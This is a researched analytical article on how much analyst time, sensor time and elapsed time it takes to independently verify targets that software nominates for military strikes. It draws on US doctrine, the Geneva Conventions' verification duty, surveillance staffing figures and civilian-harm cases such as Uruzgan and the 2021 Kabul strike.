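# The labor cost of independently checking machine target nominations

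## What an independent check of a machine nomination involves

Machine target nomination is the use of software to propose a person, vehicle or place as a military target before any human has approved it. The software is a type of decision-support system, which gathers data and proposes targets or options for people to decide on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) gives as examples the American Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that one European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, and observes that the procedures and people behind targeting get far less attention than the technology.

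Estimating the labor cost of a check requires defining what counts as one. An officer who reads a paragraph on a screen and presses a key has checked a nomination in some sense, and so has a team that kept a drone over the address for three days. Independent re-verification has a stricter meaning, which is checking a nomination against evidence and reasoning that do not come from the system that produced it.

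### From software output to strike decision

Suppose that software flags a house at the edge of a town as a weapons store because a phone linked to a known fighter spent several nights there, a drone filmed men unloading long crates from a truck, and an informant named the street. Public documents make the procedure that such a nomination would go through easiest to trace in the United States.

The targeting process depends on when the strike would happen. If planners want the house on a list for a later strike, it goes through deliberate targeting, which handles targets planned in advance. If the crates arrived this morning and may leave tonight, the house goes through dynamic targeting, which handles targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period.

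On the deliberate route, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), any command, service or agency may propose the house as a target. Intelligence analysts then build an electronic folder that records the location, the building's function, its significance to the enemy, what a strike should achieve and where the information came from. The command must have someone review the folder independently, but that reviewer checks whether it meets the standard and documents its claims, so a complete folder on the wrong house could pass.

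The vetting stage tests the intelligence itself. The command sends the folder to at least four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, and the National Security Agency, which handles intercepted communications. Each votes, within its own discipline, on whether the folder describes the house correctly. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and it abstains when it lacks the expertise or intelligence to check. A folder can therefore come back with no objections but very little confirmation. If an agency never answers, the command must not record the silence as an abstention and must tell the official who validates the target that the vote is missing.

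Not every target is vetted. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting could not be overstated, though they let commanders forgo it. Their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) makes vetting plainly optional. Commanders are to reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. Reviewers were already scarce in 2018, two years before the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven.

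In validation, operations staff and a legal adviser assess whether striking the house would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A designated authority, typically a general or admiral, then decides. Until then the house is only a candidate. (The United States defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does and entered a reservation to the alliance's doctrine over the definition.) Validation happens twice, once for planning and again for engagement. In between, staffs "nominate" the house for a strike in a given period, a step separate from the software's nomination. A board ranks the proposals and the commander approves the list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the planning cycle's lead time for strikes by aircraft at 72 hours.

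The dynamic route has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensor crews and analysts find the house, then fix it by focusing sensors on it to confirm what and where it is. This should produce positive identification, which *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) defines as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. It makes commanders, analysts, controllers and weapons operators all responsible for positive identification. Sensor crews keep the house in view while operations staff validate it, check it against lists of protected and restricted places, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Whoever holds the authority then approves or refuses the strike. The sequence has no separate step for agency vetting. Where one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, its crew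 may find and fix a target almost at once, and coordination and approval can be correspondingly brief.

Allies differ on when to identify a target. NATO (2022) recorded Italy's position that forces acquire positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting, at the fix step. Under American doctrine, crews also confirm and revalidate planned targets during execution. The difference could be large for the house, since an identification made in planning may be weeks old when the aircraft arrives.

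### Four degrees of independence

At any of these stages, a reviewer can check the software's output in more or less depth. The least thorough check is to reread the machine's summary, which identifies a weapons store with high confidence and gives coordinates and reasons. A careful reader will notice coordinates that fall in a field, or a reason that does not support the conclusion (plenty of people spend several nights in a house). But if the phone's position was accurate only to within sixty metres and the summary omits this, rereading will not reveal it. Rereading can be useful, but it is not independent re-verification, because both the evidence and the reasoning still come from the system.

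In a more thorough check, the reviewer opens the source data, playing the drone video, plotting the phone positions and reading the informant's report in the original language. The reviewer then reasons independently, but from the same evidence the system used. This catches misreadings, such as when the crates turn out to be bundles of plastic pipe, the phone positions scatter across four houses, or a translator confused two street names. It does not catch evidence that is genuine but misleading. For example, the fighter may have sold the phone to a cousin, and the phone records would not show it.

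To check a nomination independently, the reviewer has to consult other existing data, such as older imagery, another agency's reporting, or the no-strike list, which is the database of places that forces may not attack. The reviewer may learn from these sources that a nominated house became a clinic last year. Agency vetting relies largely on this kind of comparison, so an agency that abstains because it has no reporting of its own adds nothing to the check.

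Existing data may be out of date, and the system that nominated the target may already have used it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow imagery up to 90 days old in estimates of civilian harm, and up to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. Their 2016 standards let a target graphic go five years without revalidation in deliberate planning, unless a command sets a shorter limit or a crisis intervenes. The second problem is specific to machine nomination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision-support systems that take in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports and social media, and share the resulting knowledge base among their users. As such a system takes in more sources, fewer are left for checking its output independently. A reviewer who finds a second report on a nominated house still has to find out whether the system already used it, and whether it goes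 back to the same informant as the first.

The fullest check is to collect new evidence after the nomination, by pointing a camera at the house or sending someone to look. Of the four degrees, only this one can reveal changes since the last collection, such as a family moving in or a truck taking the crates away. But a drone can't show what is in the cellar, and a weapons store on a quiet day looks much like any other house. The analysts also know how the software classified the house before they start watching, which may incline them to read ordinary movements as confirmation.

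Official assurances tend not to specify how thorough a check must be. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives and said that its analysts must conduct "independent examinations" of whether a target meets the legal definitions. UPI (2024) reported its spokesman Nadav Shoshani as saying that every intelligence target requires the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. An analyst who opened the phone records and the video would satisfy these rules. It is much less clear whether one who only reread the summary would, since neither statement specifies what the examiner must look at. Requiring a second approval doesn't resolve this, because a second officer who reads the same summary adds no new evidence.

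### The legal duty to verify

The duty to verify targets comes from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, that it has no special protection, that it is a military objective, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. Adopting software does not transfer this duty away from people. For objects, Article 52(2) defines a military objective as one that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time.

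Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as "a house or other dwelling", is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. The flagged house is therefore protected unless the attacker has evidence to overcome that presumption.

The Protocol does not specify how many hours a check must take, how independent it must be, or how much doubt triggers the presumptions. What "feasible" requires when nominations arrive by the hundred is disputed. Still, a review that stops at the summary seems hard to reconcile with the text when reviewers have enough time and can easily open the source data.

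According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, which account for most of the documented cases of machine nomination.

Customary law, which binds states through general practice rather than signature, fills much of the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, links the Protocol's rules on distinguishing military from civilian targets to its own study of customary law. That study lists the duty to verify as Rule 16.

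A 2009 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff treats customary law as part of the law of war and requires all military personnel to take "reasonable precautions" to ensure that they target only military objectives, which is softer wording than "everything feasible". But the instruction also classes private housing and any structure whose function is unknown as protected, which comes close to Article 52(3) in practice. The United States long resisted the view that customary law presumes civilian status, and the Pentagon added a presumption of protection to its Law of War Manual only in 2023. Israel's Supreme Court applied customary law in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings and required thorough verification of a person's identity and activity before an attack.

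### Three costs that do not trade freely

A check takes analyst-hours, sensor-hours and elapsed time. An analyst-hour is one hour of one trained person's work on a nomination. A sensor-hour is one hour of one camera or other collector kept on one target. Elapsed time is the time between the nomination and the end of the check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make a similar distinction in their 2018 doctrine, where finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on surveillance, while the target and engage steps rely on labor and decision-making.

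Sensor time, analyst labor and elapsed time are hard to combine into one figure because they do not convert well into one another. If the reviewers watch the house for 24 hours with one camera and one analyst always at the screen, the check takes 24 sensor-hours, 24 analyst-hours in shifts, and a full day. Doubling the analysts would not shorten the watch. A second camera would add another angle on the same day but no information about the next day.

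Analysts can finish a check sooner by using existing data instead of collecting new evidence, but the check is then less independent. If the drone had already recorded 24 hours of video, three analysts could review eight hours each and finish by evening with no new sensor time, but the video would show the house as it was the day before.

A little arithmetic shows how far extra staff can help. Let the desk work take A analyst-hours divided among n analysts, the watch W hours, and outside agencies R hours to reply. If everything runs in parallel, and the desk work divides perfectly, then

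elapsed time = max(A/n, W, R)

and if each part must wait for the one before it, elapsed time is the sum of the three. Take 12 analyst-hours of desk work, three analysts, a 24-hour watch and agencies that need 48 hours. In parallel the check takes 48 hours, and in sequence 76. Doubling the analysts saves nothing in the first case and two hours in the second. The desk figure is made up for illustration, but 48 hours is the limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set for expedited vetting.

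No military publishes a standard figure for the hours of work that one target requires. The nearest official numbers are the vetting limits in the 2016 standards, which allow ten working days for a routine reply, 48 hours for an expedited one, and about 20 candidate targets per session. Dividing ten days by 20 targets does not give the labor per target, because the limits describe elapsed time, and how many analysts in each agency work on a session, and for how long, is not public. Working-level guidance is even harder to obtain. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual that all the main US services share, has restricted distribution.

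Anyone who wants to estimate hours per target must piece the figure together from training courses, staffing levels and records of particular strikes, all of which distort it in known ways. Course timings come from a simplified task done under supervision. Staffing figures include idle hours. Investigators mostly reconstruct in detail the strikes that went wrong, so the timings from those strikes may be a poor guide to routine reviews.

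## Confirming what the target is

American procedure puts identification before the other checks. Even a careful estimate of the harm around a building is worth little if the building is the wrong one. In their 2009 instruction on estimating civilian harm, the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct an analyst who lacks positive identification to stop until someone has established it.

### What "reasonable certainty" asks for

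The full definition requires reasonable certainty about a "functionally and geospatially defined object of attack", which must also be a lawful target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. An analyst has to separately establish the object's function, its location and whether it is a lawful target.

The analyst defines an object functionally by working out what people use it for. The main US database of facilities has a five-digit code for each function, such as 43420 for a medical clinic and 49730 for an ordinary residence. If software flags a house as a weapons store, the analyst must decide whether the evidence justifies classifying it as anything other than a residence. The analyst defines the object geospatially by drawing its outline and separating it from the buildings around it. A phone position accurate to sixty metres can't identify a single building on a street of houses.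 Even if the analyst gets the function and outline right, the legal assessment can still rule out a strike, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

The Joint Chiefs put no number on "reasonable certainty" that a target has been correctly identified, although they do express location error as the radius of a circle that contains the target's true position 90 percent of the time. Lawyers have not agreed on a number either. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. According to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, the minimum under international law varies with conditions on the ground, and the law may be more restrictive outside areas of active hostilities. The same evidence about the house might therefore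 be enough during a battle but not in a quiet province.

The lack of a numerical threshold for "reasonably certain" matters more as the number of targets grows. A command could describe its analysts as reasonably certain whether each confirmation has a 90 percent or a 99 percent chance of being right. Across 200 confirmed targets, it should expect about 20 errors at 90 percent and two at 99 percent.

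In the 2015 version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the procedure's opening question from whether the analyst could identify the target to whether the target had been identified. They explained that identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates damage, and they left each combatant command to set its own identification procedures. Under the new wording, an analyst can start from an identification that another office made weeks earlier, and has to ask that office how good it was.

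### Checking a building

The Joint Chiefs set out steps without times, so the durations given here are estimates based on the work that each step involves.

It makes sense to start with the outline, since the later searches depend on knowing which building is in question. Analysts normally draw it on imagery, or on maps and charts if they have no imagery. For protected sites, which need the same accuracy as targets, the Joint Chiefs consider street addresses of little use and ask for precise center and corner points. In the example, the informant named only a street and the phone data cover several houses, so the analyst has to match the drone video to mapped imagery. That takes minutes for a detached house and could take hours in a dense block with shared walls.

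Finding a structure's current function takes longer. The analyst reads the reports behind the nomination, replays the video and looks for innocent explanations. The burden of proof makes this easier, because a structure of unknown function counts as civilian. The work takes hours, especially if some of the material needs translating. The Joint Chiefs call the stage of their procedure that includes this work its most important and complex step.

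The analyst then compares recent imagery with older imagery. A new entrance, a row of parked ambulances or a fenced yard may show that the building's use has changed. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the US research organization CNA, proposes software that would flag such differences, for example extra vehicles near a building. With both images at hand, the comparison takes minutes or perhaps an hour, though someone still has to work out what the extra vehicles mean. If the latest image is too old, the analyst needs a new one. A recent image does not guarantee a recent database entry, and the Joint Chiefs specify that their 90-day and 180-day limits on imagery do not set a schedule for refreshing the database.

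Checking the no-strike list takes minutes if the records are sound. The Joint Chiefs warned commands in 2009 to look for several faults:

- wrong coordinates, or coordinates that simply mark the city center
- several identification numbers or names for one place
- numbers and names that do not match
- wrong category codes, or several codes under one number

Different errors in the database make different searches fail. If a clinic's record gives the coordinates of the town center, a map overlay will show nothing at the flagged house. If someone coded the clinic as a shop, it may be missing from the list of protected sites, because commands start that list by querying the database for protected categories. A reviewer should therefore search by position, name and category. When records conflict, the check can take hours instead of minutes, because the reviewer has to contact whoever maintains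 them.

A search of the list that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The core of the list is places such as embassies, hospitals, schools and religious sites, while private homes are in a second category that may or may not be included. When no target list or search area directs the work, the Joint Chiefs give national capitals the highest priority for building up records and towns of fewer than 20,000 people the lowest. They also expect aid groups and other outsiders to report sites by phone, fax, e-mail or in person, often with incomplete details. A new clinic in a small town could therefore be missing even if no one made an obvious mistake.

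Software can query more lists at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that makes operators check user-chosen data sources for nearby schools, hospitals and housing. This helps when one source fills a gap in another, but not when the same faulty record was copied into all of them.

The remaining step is to look for a second type of source, such as an intercepted call to set beside an informant's report. The value of a second source depends on its independence, and a simple calculation shows how much:

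odds after checking = odds before × strength of source 1 × strength of source 2

Here, "strength" is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the house were a weapons store than if it were not. Suppose the odds start even and each source has a strength of three. One source raises the probability to 75 percent, and two independent sources raise it to 90 percent. But if the man on the intercepted call was only repeating what the informant had told him, the probability stays at 75 percent, and an analyst who counts both sources will believe it is 90 percent. The starting odds matter as much, because if only one in ten such nominations is correct, two independent sources of this strength raise the probability to only 50 percent.

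Tracing where each report came from takes hours, and finding a second source may require new collection. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and the law of war, argues that legal judgments depend on the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment.

### Checking a person

When the target is a person, the analyst has to ask who he is, what he does and where he is now. Evidence on one of these questions may be useless for the others. US policy has made a similar distinction. Just Security's account of the Trump administration's reported guidance on strikes separates the decision that an individual is a terrorist target from the test of reasonable certainty about the specific target that officials approved.

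When a fighter's phone has spent several nights at a house, an analyst establishing his identity has to connect the phone and the name to one living man, using voice, contacts, travel or photographs. This takes hours, and it fails if the man sold the phone or shares his name with a neighbor.

A person's role is harder to confirm because it depends on what they do. One would expect a commander to call fighters often, but also a doctor, a brother or a man who sells them petrol. If several good reports describe what the person does, the analyst can review them in hours. Otherwise someone has to watch the person, which may take days.

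Confirming a targeted person's present location always requires collecting new data, because existing data show only where he was. Even with live video, forces can lose track of a threatening vehicle and follow a civilian one instead, as in cases Lewis and Ilachinski describe. They suggest software that would warn operators when this happens.

An analyst can be fairly sure of each answer but much less sure that all of them are right. If the analyst is 90 percent sure of each of the man's identity, role and location, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90 percent sure of all three, the analyst would need to be nearly 97 percent sure of each. In practice the errors overlap, since one phone may support all three answers, and the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

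| Check | Likely cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building: outline | Minutes, or hours in a dense block | One drawing task on good imagery; shared walls need more views |
| Building: current function | Hours | Reading reports, replaying video, translating |
| Building: old and new imagery | Minutes to an hour, or new collection | Quick if both images exist |
| Building: no-strike list | Minutes, or hours if records conflict | A database query, then contact with whoever keeps the record |
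| Building: second type of source | Hours, or new collection | Searching other holdings and tracing each report to its origin |
| Person: identity | Hours | Matching phones, names and images across records |
| Person: role | Hours, or new collection | Needs evidence of conduct on several occasions |
| Person: present location | New collection | Existing data show only past positions |

### How often misidentification causes civilian harm

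In 2009 the Joint Chiefs wrote that, according to recent feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentifying the target. They repeated this in a 2015 footnote, without the word "recent". Neither version gives a sample, a period or a percentage, so the remark is better evidence of what senior staff believed than of the actual share of incidents caused by misidentification.

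Larry Lewis, who spent years studying US operations for CNA, provides more detailed evidence. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, he called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In a 2018 CNA paper, he attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there to misidentification.

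Later accounts attach a large sample to this figure. An article in Lawfare reports that experts studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of those in Afghanistan. According to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, the 2,000 incidents come from 20 years of military operations, so 2,000 is not necessarily the number of Afghan incidents. Lewis's 2018 figure is also a share of casualties, while the Lawfare figure is a share of incidents. The two can differ widely when one airstrike harms dozens of people.

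The underlying records are uneven too. Lewis and Ilachinski write that CNA reconstructed cases from military records, supplemented by open sources and information from civil society. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis acknowledged that reliable casualty numbers for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. The share may also be specific to that war. Fighters there wore no uniforms and lived among civilians, whereas the enemy in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was mostly a regular army, which was generally located away from civilian areas and was easier to recognize.

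Many of the Afghan errors happened when soldiers acted in self-defense against people they judged were about to attack them. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which they had come under fire before. Attacks had come every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The attack that followed killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and had used their headscarves to carry it.

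A deliberate strike on a nominated house allows more time than the soldiers had, so the Afghan share is not an error rate for machine nominations. But reviewers who already know the software's label could still do what the soldiers did and fit ambiguous details to what they expect.

Some of the remedies take little labor. In February 2010, US snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch carrying what looked like a weapon. Afghan police who were with the sniper team then realized that he was a local farmer. If the snipers had been able to ask the police first, it might have taken less than a minute. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those that international forces conducted alone. It also recommended better optics and "tactical patience", meaning that troops wait when they can.

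More accurate weapons would not have helped in either case. As Lewis and Ilachinski point out, a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians if the attacker has mistaken them for the target. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which covers US counterterrorism strikes, likewise treats misidentification separately from the failure to detect civilians nearby. The difference matters for staffing because hours spent estimating harm to nearby civilians do not protect people whom the analyst has already classified as enemies.

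### The Uruzgan convoy

On February 21, 2010, a US airstrike hit a convoy in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province after hours of surveillance. Lewis describes the strike in his 2018 CNA paper, drawing on *Improving Lethal Action* (2014), his study of US counterterrorism operations.

A Special Forces team had landed before dawn with Afghan soldiers and police and was waiting for daylight to search the area. It received intelligence that enemy forces were going to attack. The crew of a Predator drone then saw two SUVs driving south toward the team and assumed they were carrying those forces.

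The crew watched for about three and a half hours as the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck joined the vehicles. A convoy driving away is weak evidence of an imminent attack, though none of this proved that the passengers were civilians.

Trained imagery analysts at another site were examining the same video, but they could reach the ground force only through the Predator crew. Their descriptions often differed from the crew's and were less aggressive overall. The analysts reported children to the crew, but the ground force, which was responsible for the decision to attack, did not know this.

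Helicopters fired Hellfire missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at people. The pilots stopped when they saw some of them running away in the kind of brightly colored clothes that Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

The Predator alone spent about 3.5 sensor-hours on the convoy. If just one imagery analyst watched throughout, that adds 3.5 analyst-hours, and the real figure was probably higher. This was a long observation by the standards of dynamic targeting, and during it the analysts noticed children, which should have stopped the strike. More watching would have helped little while their reports passed through a crew that had already decided what the vehicles were. A direct call between the analysts and the ground commander would have taken minutes.

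Uruzgan is a single case, but it shows that hours of observation are a poor measure of how well anyone has checked an identification. A better record would also state what would have counted as evidence against the identification, and whether the person who made the decision heard about any such observation.

### Published figures on hours per target

*Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study (Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues, 2016), contains one of the few public clues to how much labor a target takes. A cover note in the study describes a ten-member target analysis team that located more than 4,300 compounds and passed their positions to coalition forces.

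The note does not give the team's working time, and the average time per compound depends almost entirely on it. If each member worked 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year, the average would be 4.7 analyst-hours per compound. If each worked 160 hours, or one month, it would be 22 minutes. Locating a compound is only part of confirming what it is. According to the note, the team's work led to the seizure of three weapons caches and more than $2 million in narcotics, but the note does not give the number of compounds that had any military use.

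A much larger figure comes from retired Air Force general David Deptula, who told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, according to planners in 2015, approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He attributed this to restrictions that put some targets off limits unless it was completely certain that there would be no collateral damage. However, the 45 days are elapsed time, and much of it may have been waiting. They also reflect the demand for certainty about harm to civilians more than the work of identifying the target.

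A rough estimate for confirming a building is three to eight analyst-hours. This assumes one to three hours to find the building's function, one to three to trace a second source, half an hour to an hour to compare imagery, and another half hour to an hour in total for the outline and the no-strike list. It also assumes that adequate data already exist and that the records do not conflict, and it excludes the time outside agencies spend on vetting. A named person would usually take longer, because identity and role need separate searches and finding the person's present location requires a sensor.

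## Watching the pattern of life

Confirming a building from existing records may take three to eight analyst-hours, but those records seldom show whether a family sleeps there or how a suspect spends his week. To learn this, analysts use pattern-of-life observation, keeping a camera on a person or place long enough to see who is there, when, and doing what. This takes a great deal of sensor time, and extra staff cannot shorten the minimum observation period.

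### What observation over time can establish

In the running example, a drone filmed men unloading long crates at the flagged house. The building may be a workshop if trucks deliver there every morning, but a weapons store is more plausible if the only delivery in a week came at two in the morning. The clip fits both explanations, and analysts need to know the house's routine before they can recognize a departure from it.

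Several days of video also help show who else uses the building. Children who leave with schoolbags and return at noon probably live there, while a man who comes once with a toolbox probably does not. Telling a fighter from a neighbor is harder, because on any one day both may park outside, carry a phone and talk to the same people. Analysts may need many days of video to tell them apart, for example by seeing whether a man goes from the house to a job or to other addresses they already suspect.

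Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), describe how American special operations forces watched people in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2004 to 2007. Video analysts who stayed on one man long enough learned to recognize his walk, clothes, companions and parking habits. By following him and noting every place and person he visited, they mapped the network around him, a method Flynn and colleagues call nodal analysis. All three were serving officers writing about methods they considered successful, and they do not report how often analysts identified the wrong man.

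Nodal analysis can mislead because aid workers and plumbers also visit many addresses. If analysts start with the wrong man, each of his stops can add an innocent person to the map. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that video can track a person, and an intercepted signal can locate one, without necessarily revealing who he is. Informants can report what someone intends but may not know exactly where he is. The task forces therefore combined these sources.

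Observation can also help a commander choose when to strike. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations in the Middle East, and a colonel quoted by its air component, AFCENT, said that pattern of life lets forces attack "at a time and a place of our choosing". If everyone except the suspect leaves the flagged house between eight and noon, a strike at ten would endanger fewer people than one at night.

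An overhead camera cannot count people who stay indoors. An infant, a bedridden grandparent or a family sheltering from the fighting may not appear in days of video, so seeing no one in the courtyard is weak evidence that the house is empty.

### Why extra analysts cannot shorten the watch

A daily cycle takes at least 24 hours to observe. A camera that watches the house only from eight in the morning until four in the afternoon does not show who sleeps there at night. A weekly cycle takes at least seven days, since Friday prayers, a market day or a grandmother's regular visit may happen only once a week. If analysts do not know which day a weekly event falls on, a one-day watch has a 14 percent chance of including it and a three-day watch has a 43 percent chance.

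Analysts need at least one day to see a daily routine once and one week to see a weekly one. To find out whether the routine repeats, they need to see it at least twice, which takes two days or two weeks. Adding cameras or analysts cannot shorten these periods.

A commander who wants to strike when nobody is around needs evidence of absence, which builds up slowly. Suppose that analysts find the courtyard empty at three o'clock on each of *n* days. To see how often people might still be there at that hour, let *p* be the chance on any given day, and find the value at which an unbroken run of empty afternoons would occur only one time in twenty:

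(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After one day, *p* is 95 percent, so a single empty afternoon rules out almost nothing. It falls to about 35 percent after seven days and 10 percent after 30. The calculation assumes that the days are alike and independent, which is optimistic in a war. If a family fleeing the fighting moves in on the eighth day, the first seven days of video are a poor guide.

### What one orbit takes

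The US Air Force counts continuous drone surveillance in orbits, or combat air patrols. An orbit is one 24-hour surveillance post, with the aircraft, crews and analysts that sustain it. It commonly uses four aircraft because they take turns over the target, and more if the base is far away. In 2010 the Air Force priced a set of four Reaper drones with their sensors at $53.5 million.

RAND broke down the staffing of one Predator or Reaper orbit in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), using Air Force figures from 2010 and 2011.

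| Part of the orbit | People | Main roles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote flight control | 49 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 5 mission coordinators, 24 maintenance, leadership and administrative staff |
| Launch and recovery near the war zone | 59 | 3 pilots, 3 sensor operators, 53 maintenance staff |
| Intelligence analysis | 84 | 30 video analysts, 23 signals analysts, 31 maintenance and support staff |
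| Total | 192 | |

The total is a maximum that includes cover for shifts, leave and illness, and orbits run from the same site can share some staff. *Apples and Oranges*, an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine item, gives about 170 people for the same kind of orbit. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the number was about 260 for the larger, high-flying Global Hawk, including some 160 imagery analysts.

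Far fewer people work on the video at any one moment. Official standards called for a crew of seven, but RAND found that the larger sites typically used three or four. At least one analyst watched the screen continuously, another communicated with the drone's crew and the unit on the ground, and a third person supervised. From these figures it is possible to work out what a watch costs:

| | 24-hour watch | Seven-day watch |
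|---|---|---|
| Sensor-hours | 24 | 168 |
| Analyst-hours, one viewer only | 24 | 168 |
| Analyst-hours, typical crew (average 3.5) | 84 | 588 |
| Analyst-hours, official crew of seven | 168 | 1,176 |

A one-day watch therefore takes at least three times as many analyst-hours as confirming a building from good records. A seven-day watch with a typical crew takes at least 70 times as many.

Running the whole orbit takes even more labor. If all 192 people work 40 hours a week, a week of continuous video takes 7,680 working hours, or about 46 for each hour of video. This is an upper bound because the staffing total includes people on leave and the orbit also collects signals.

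A single orbit may not be enough for one target. If two men leave a house in different directions, one narrow camera can follow only one of them, and it can't watch the house while it does. Flynn and colleagues considered three orbits generally the best practice for pinning down a target's location and then capturing or killing him, because a force could keep watching the target while it followed vehicles and mapped the network. Over seven days, three orbits use 504 sensor-hours and, with typical crews, 1,764 analyst-hours.

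Commanders have usually had to choose between watching more targets and watching each one for longer. According to Flynn and colleagues, conventional units tended to watch many targets briefly, while special operations forces watched a few for much longer. One orbit can complete at most 52 week-long watches in a year, so the number of orbits needed rises in proportion to the number of nominations.

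### How long forces have watched in practice

The best-known long watch preceded the 2006 airstrike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Flynn and colleagues report that it took more than 600 hours of surveillance and reconnaissance to track and observe the network that led to him. One orbit would take 25 days to supply 600 hours, and three orbits would take a little over eight days. The figure covers a whole network, so it does not measure how long cameras watched the house where he died. It also comes from a search for one of the most wanted men in the world, in which informants, detainees and intercepted signals helped direct the cameras.

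Some strikes have followed almost no aerial observation. On March 17, 2017, Iraqi troops fighting Islamic State in west Mosul came under sniper fire, and they and their coalition partners called in an airstrike on a building without knowing that civilians were inside. Pulse Nigeria's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike* reports the US investigator's explanation that bad weather had kept drones from filming the area for two days.

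However, CENTCOM's summary of the investigation said that Iraqi troops had held the same line for three days, watching the sector continuously with a direct view of the building. It concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there. Drone video from the two missing days might have shown people going in, but the case also shows how little an outside view may reveal about people sheltering indoors.

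In 2021 the New York Times reviewed confidential Pentagon files on more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East. The Times found that poor intelligence had contributed to thousands of civilian deaths, according to *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed intelligence’ in US air war*, an AFP account in the South China Morning Post.

A Predator crew watched a convoy in Uruzgan for three and a half hours in 2010, and the watch that ended in Kabul in 2021 lasted eight hours. Both durations fall between these extremes.

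### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone followed an aid worker's car across the city and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed CENTCOM, gave a timed account of the day at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

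Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, American forces received more than 60 intelligence reports, some of them conflicting, about imminent threats from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in these reports. On the morning of August 29, the Americans flew as many as six Reaper drones over a compound they believed ISIS-K planners were using.

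At 8:52 a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove on. They picked up another man with a bag at 9:05, and at 9:35 they reached a compound that included an office of the aid group Nutrition and Education International. At 11:19 they unloaded bags and jugs from the trunk. Around noon they drove to an office building, and by 2:00 they were back at the aid group's compound, where several men loaded the trunk. The car left at 3:47 and dropped off its passengers one by one. At 4:51 it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, where the Hellfire missile hit it at 4:53.

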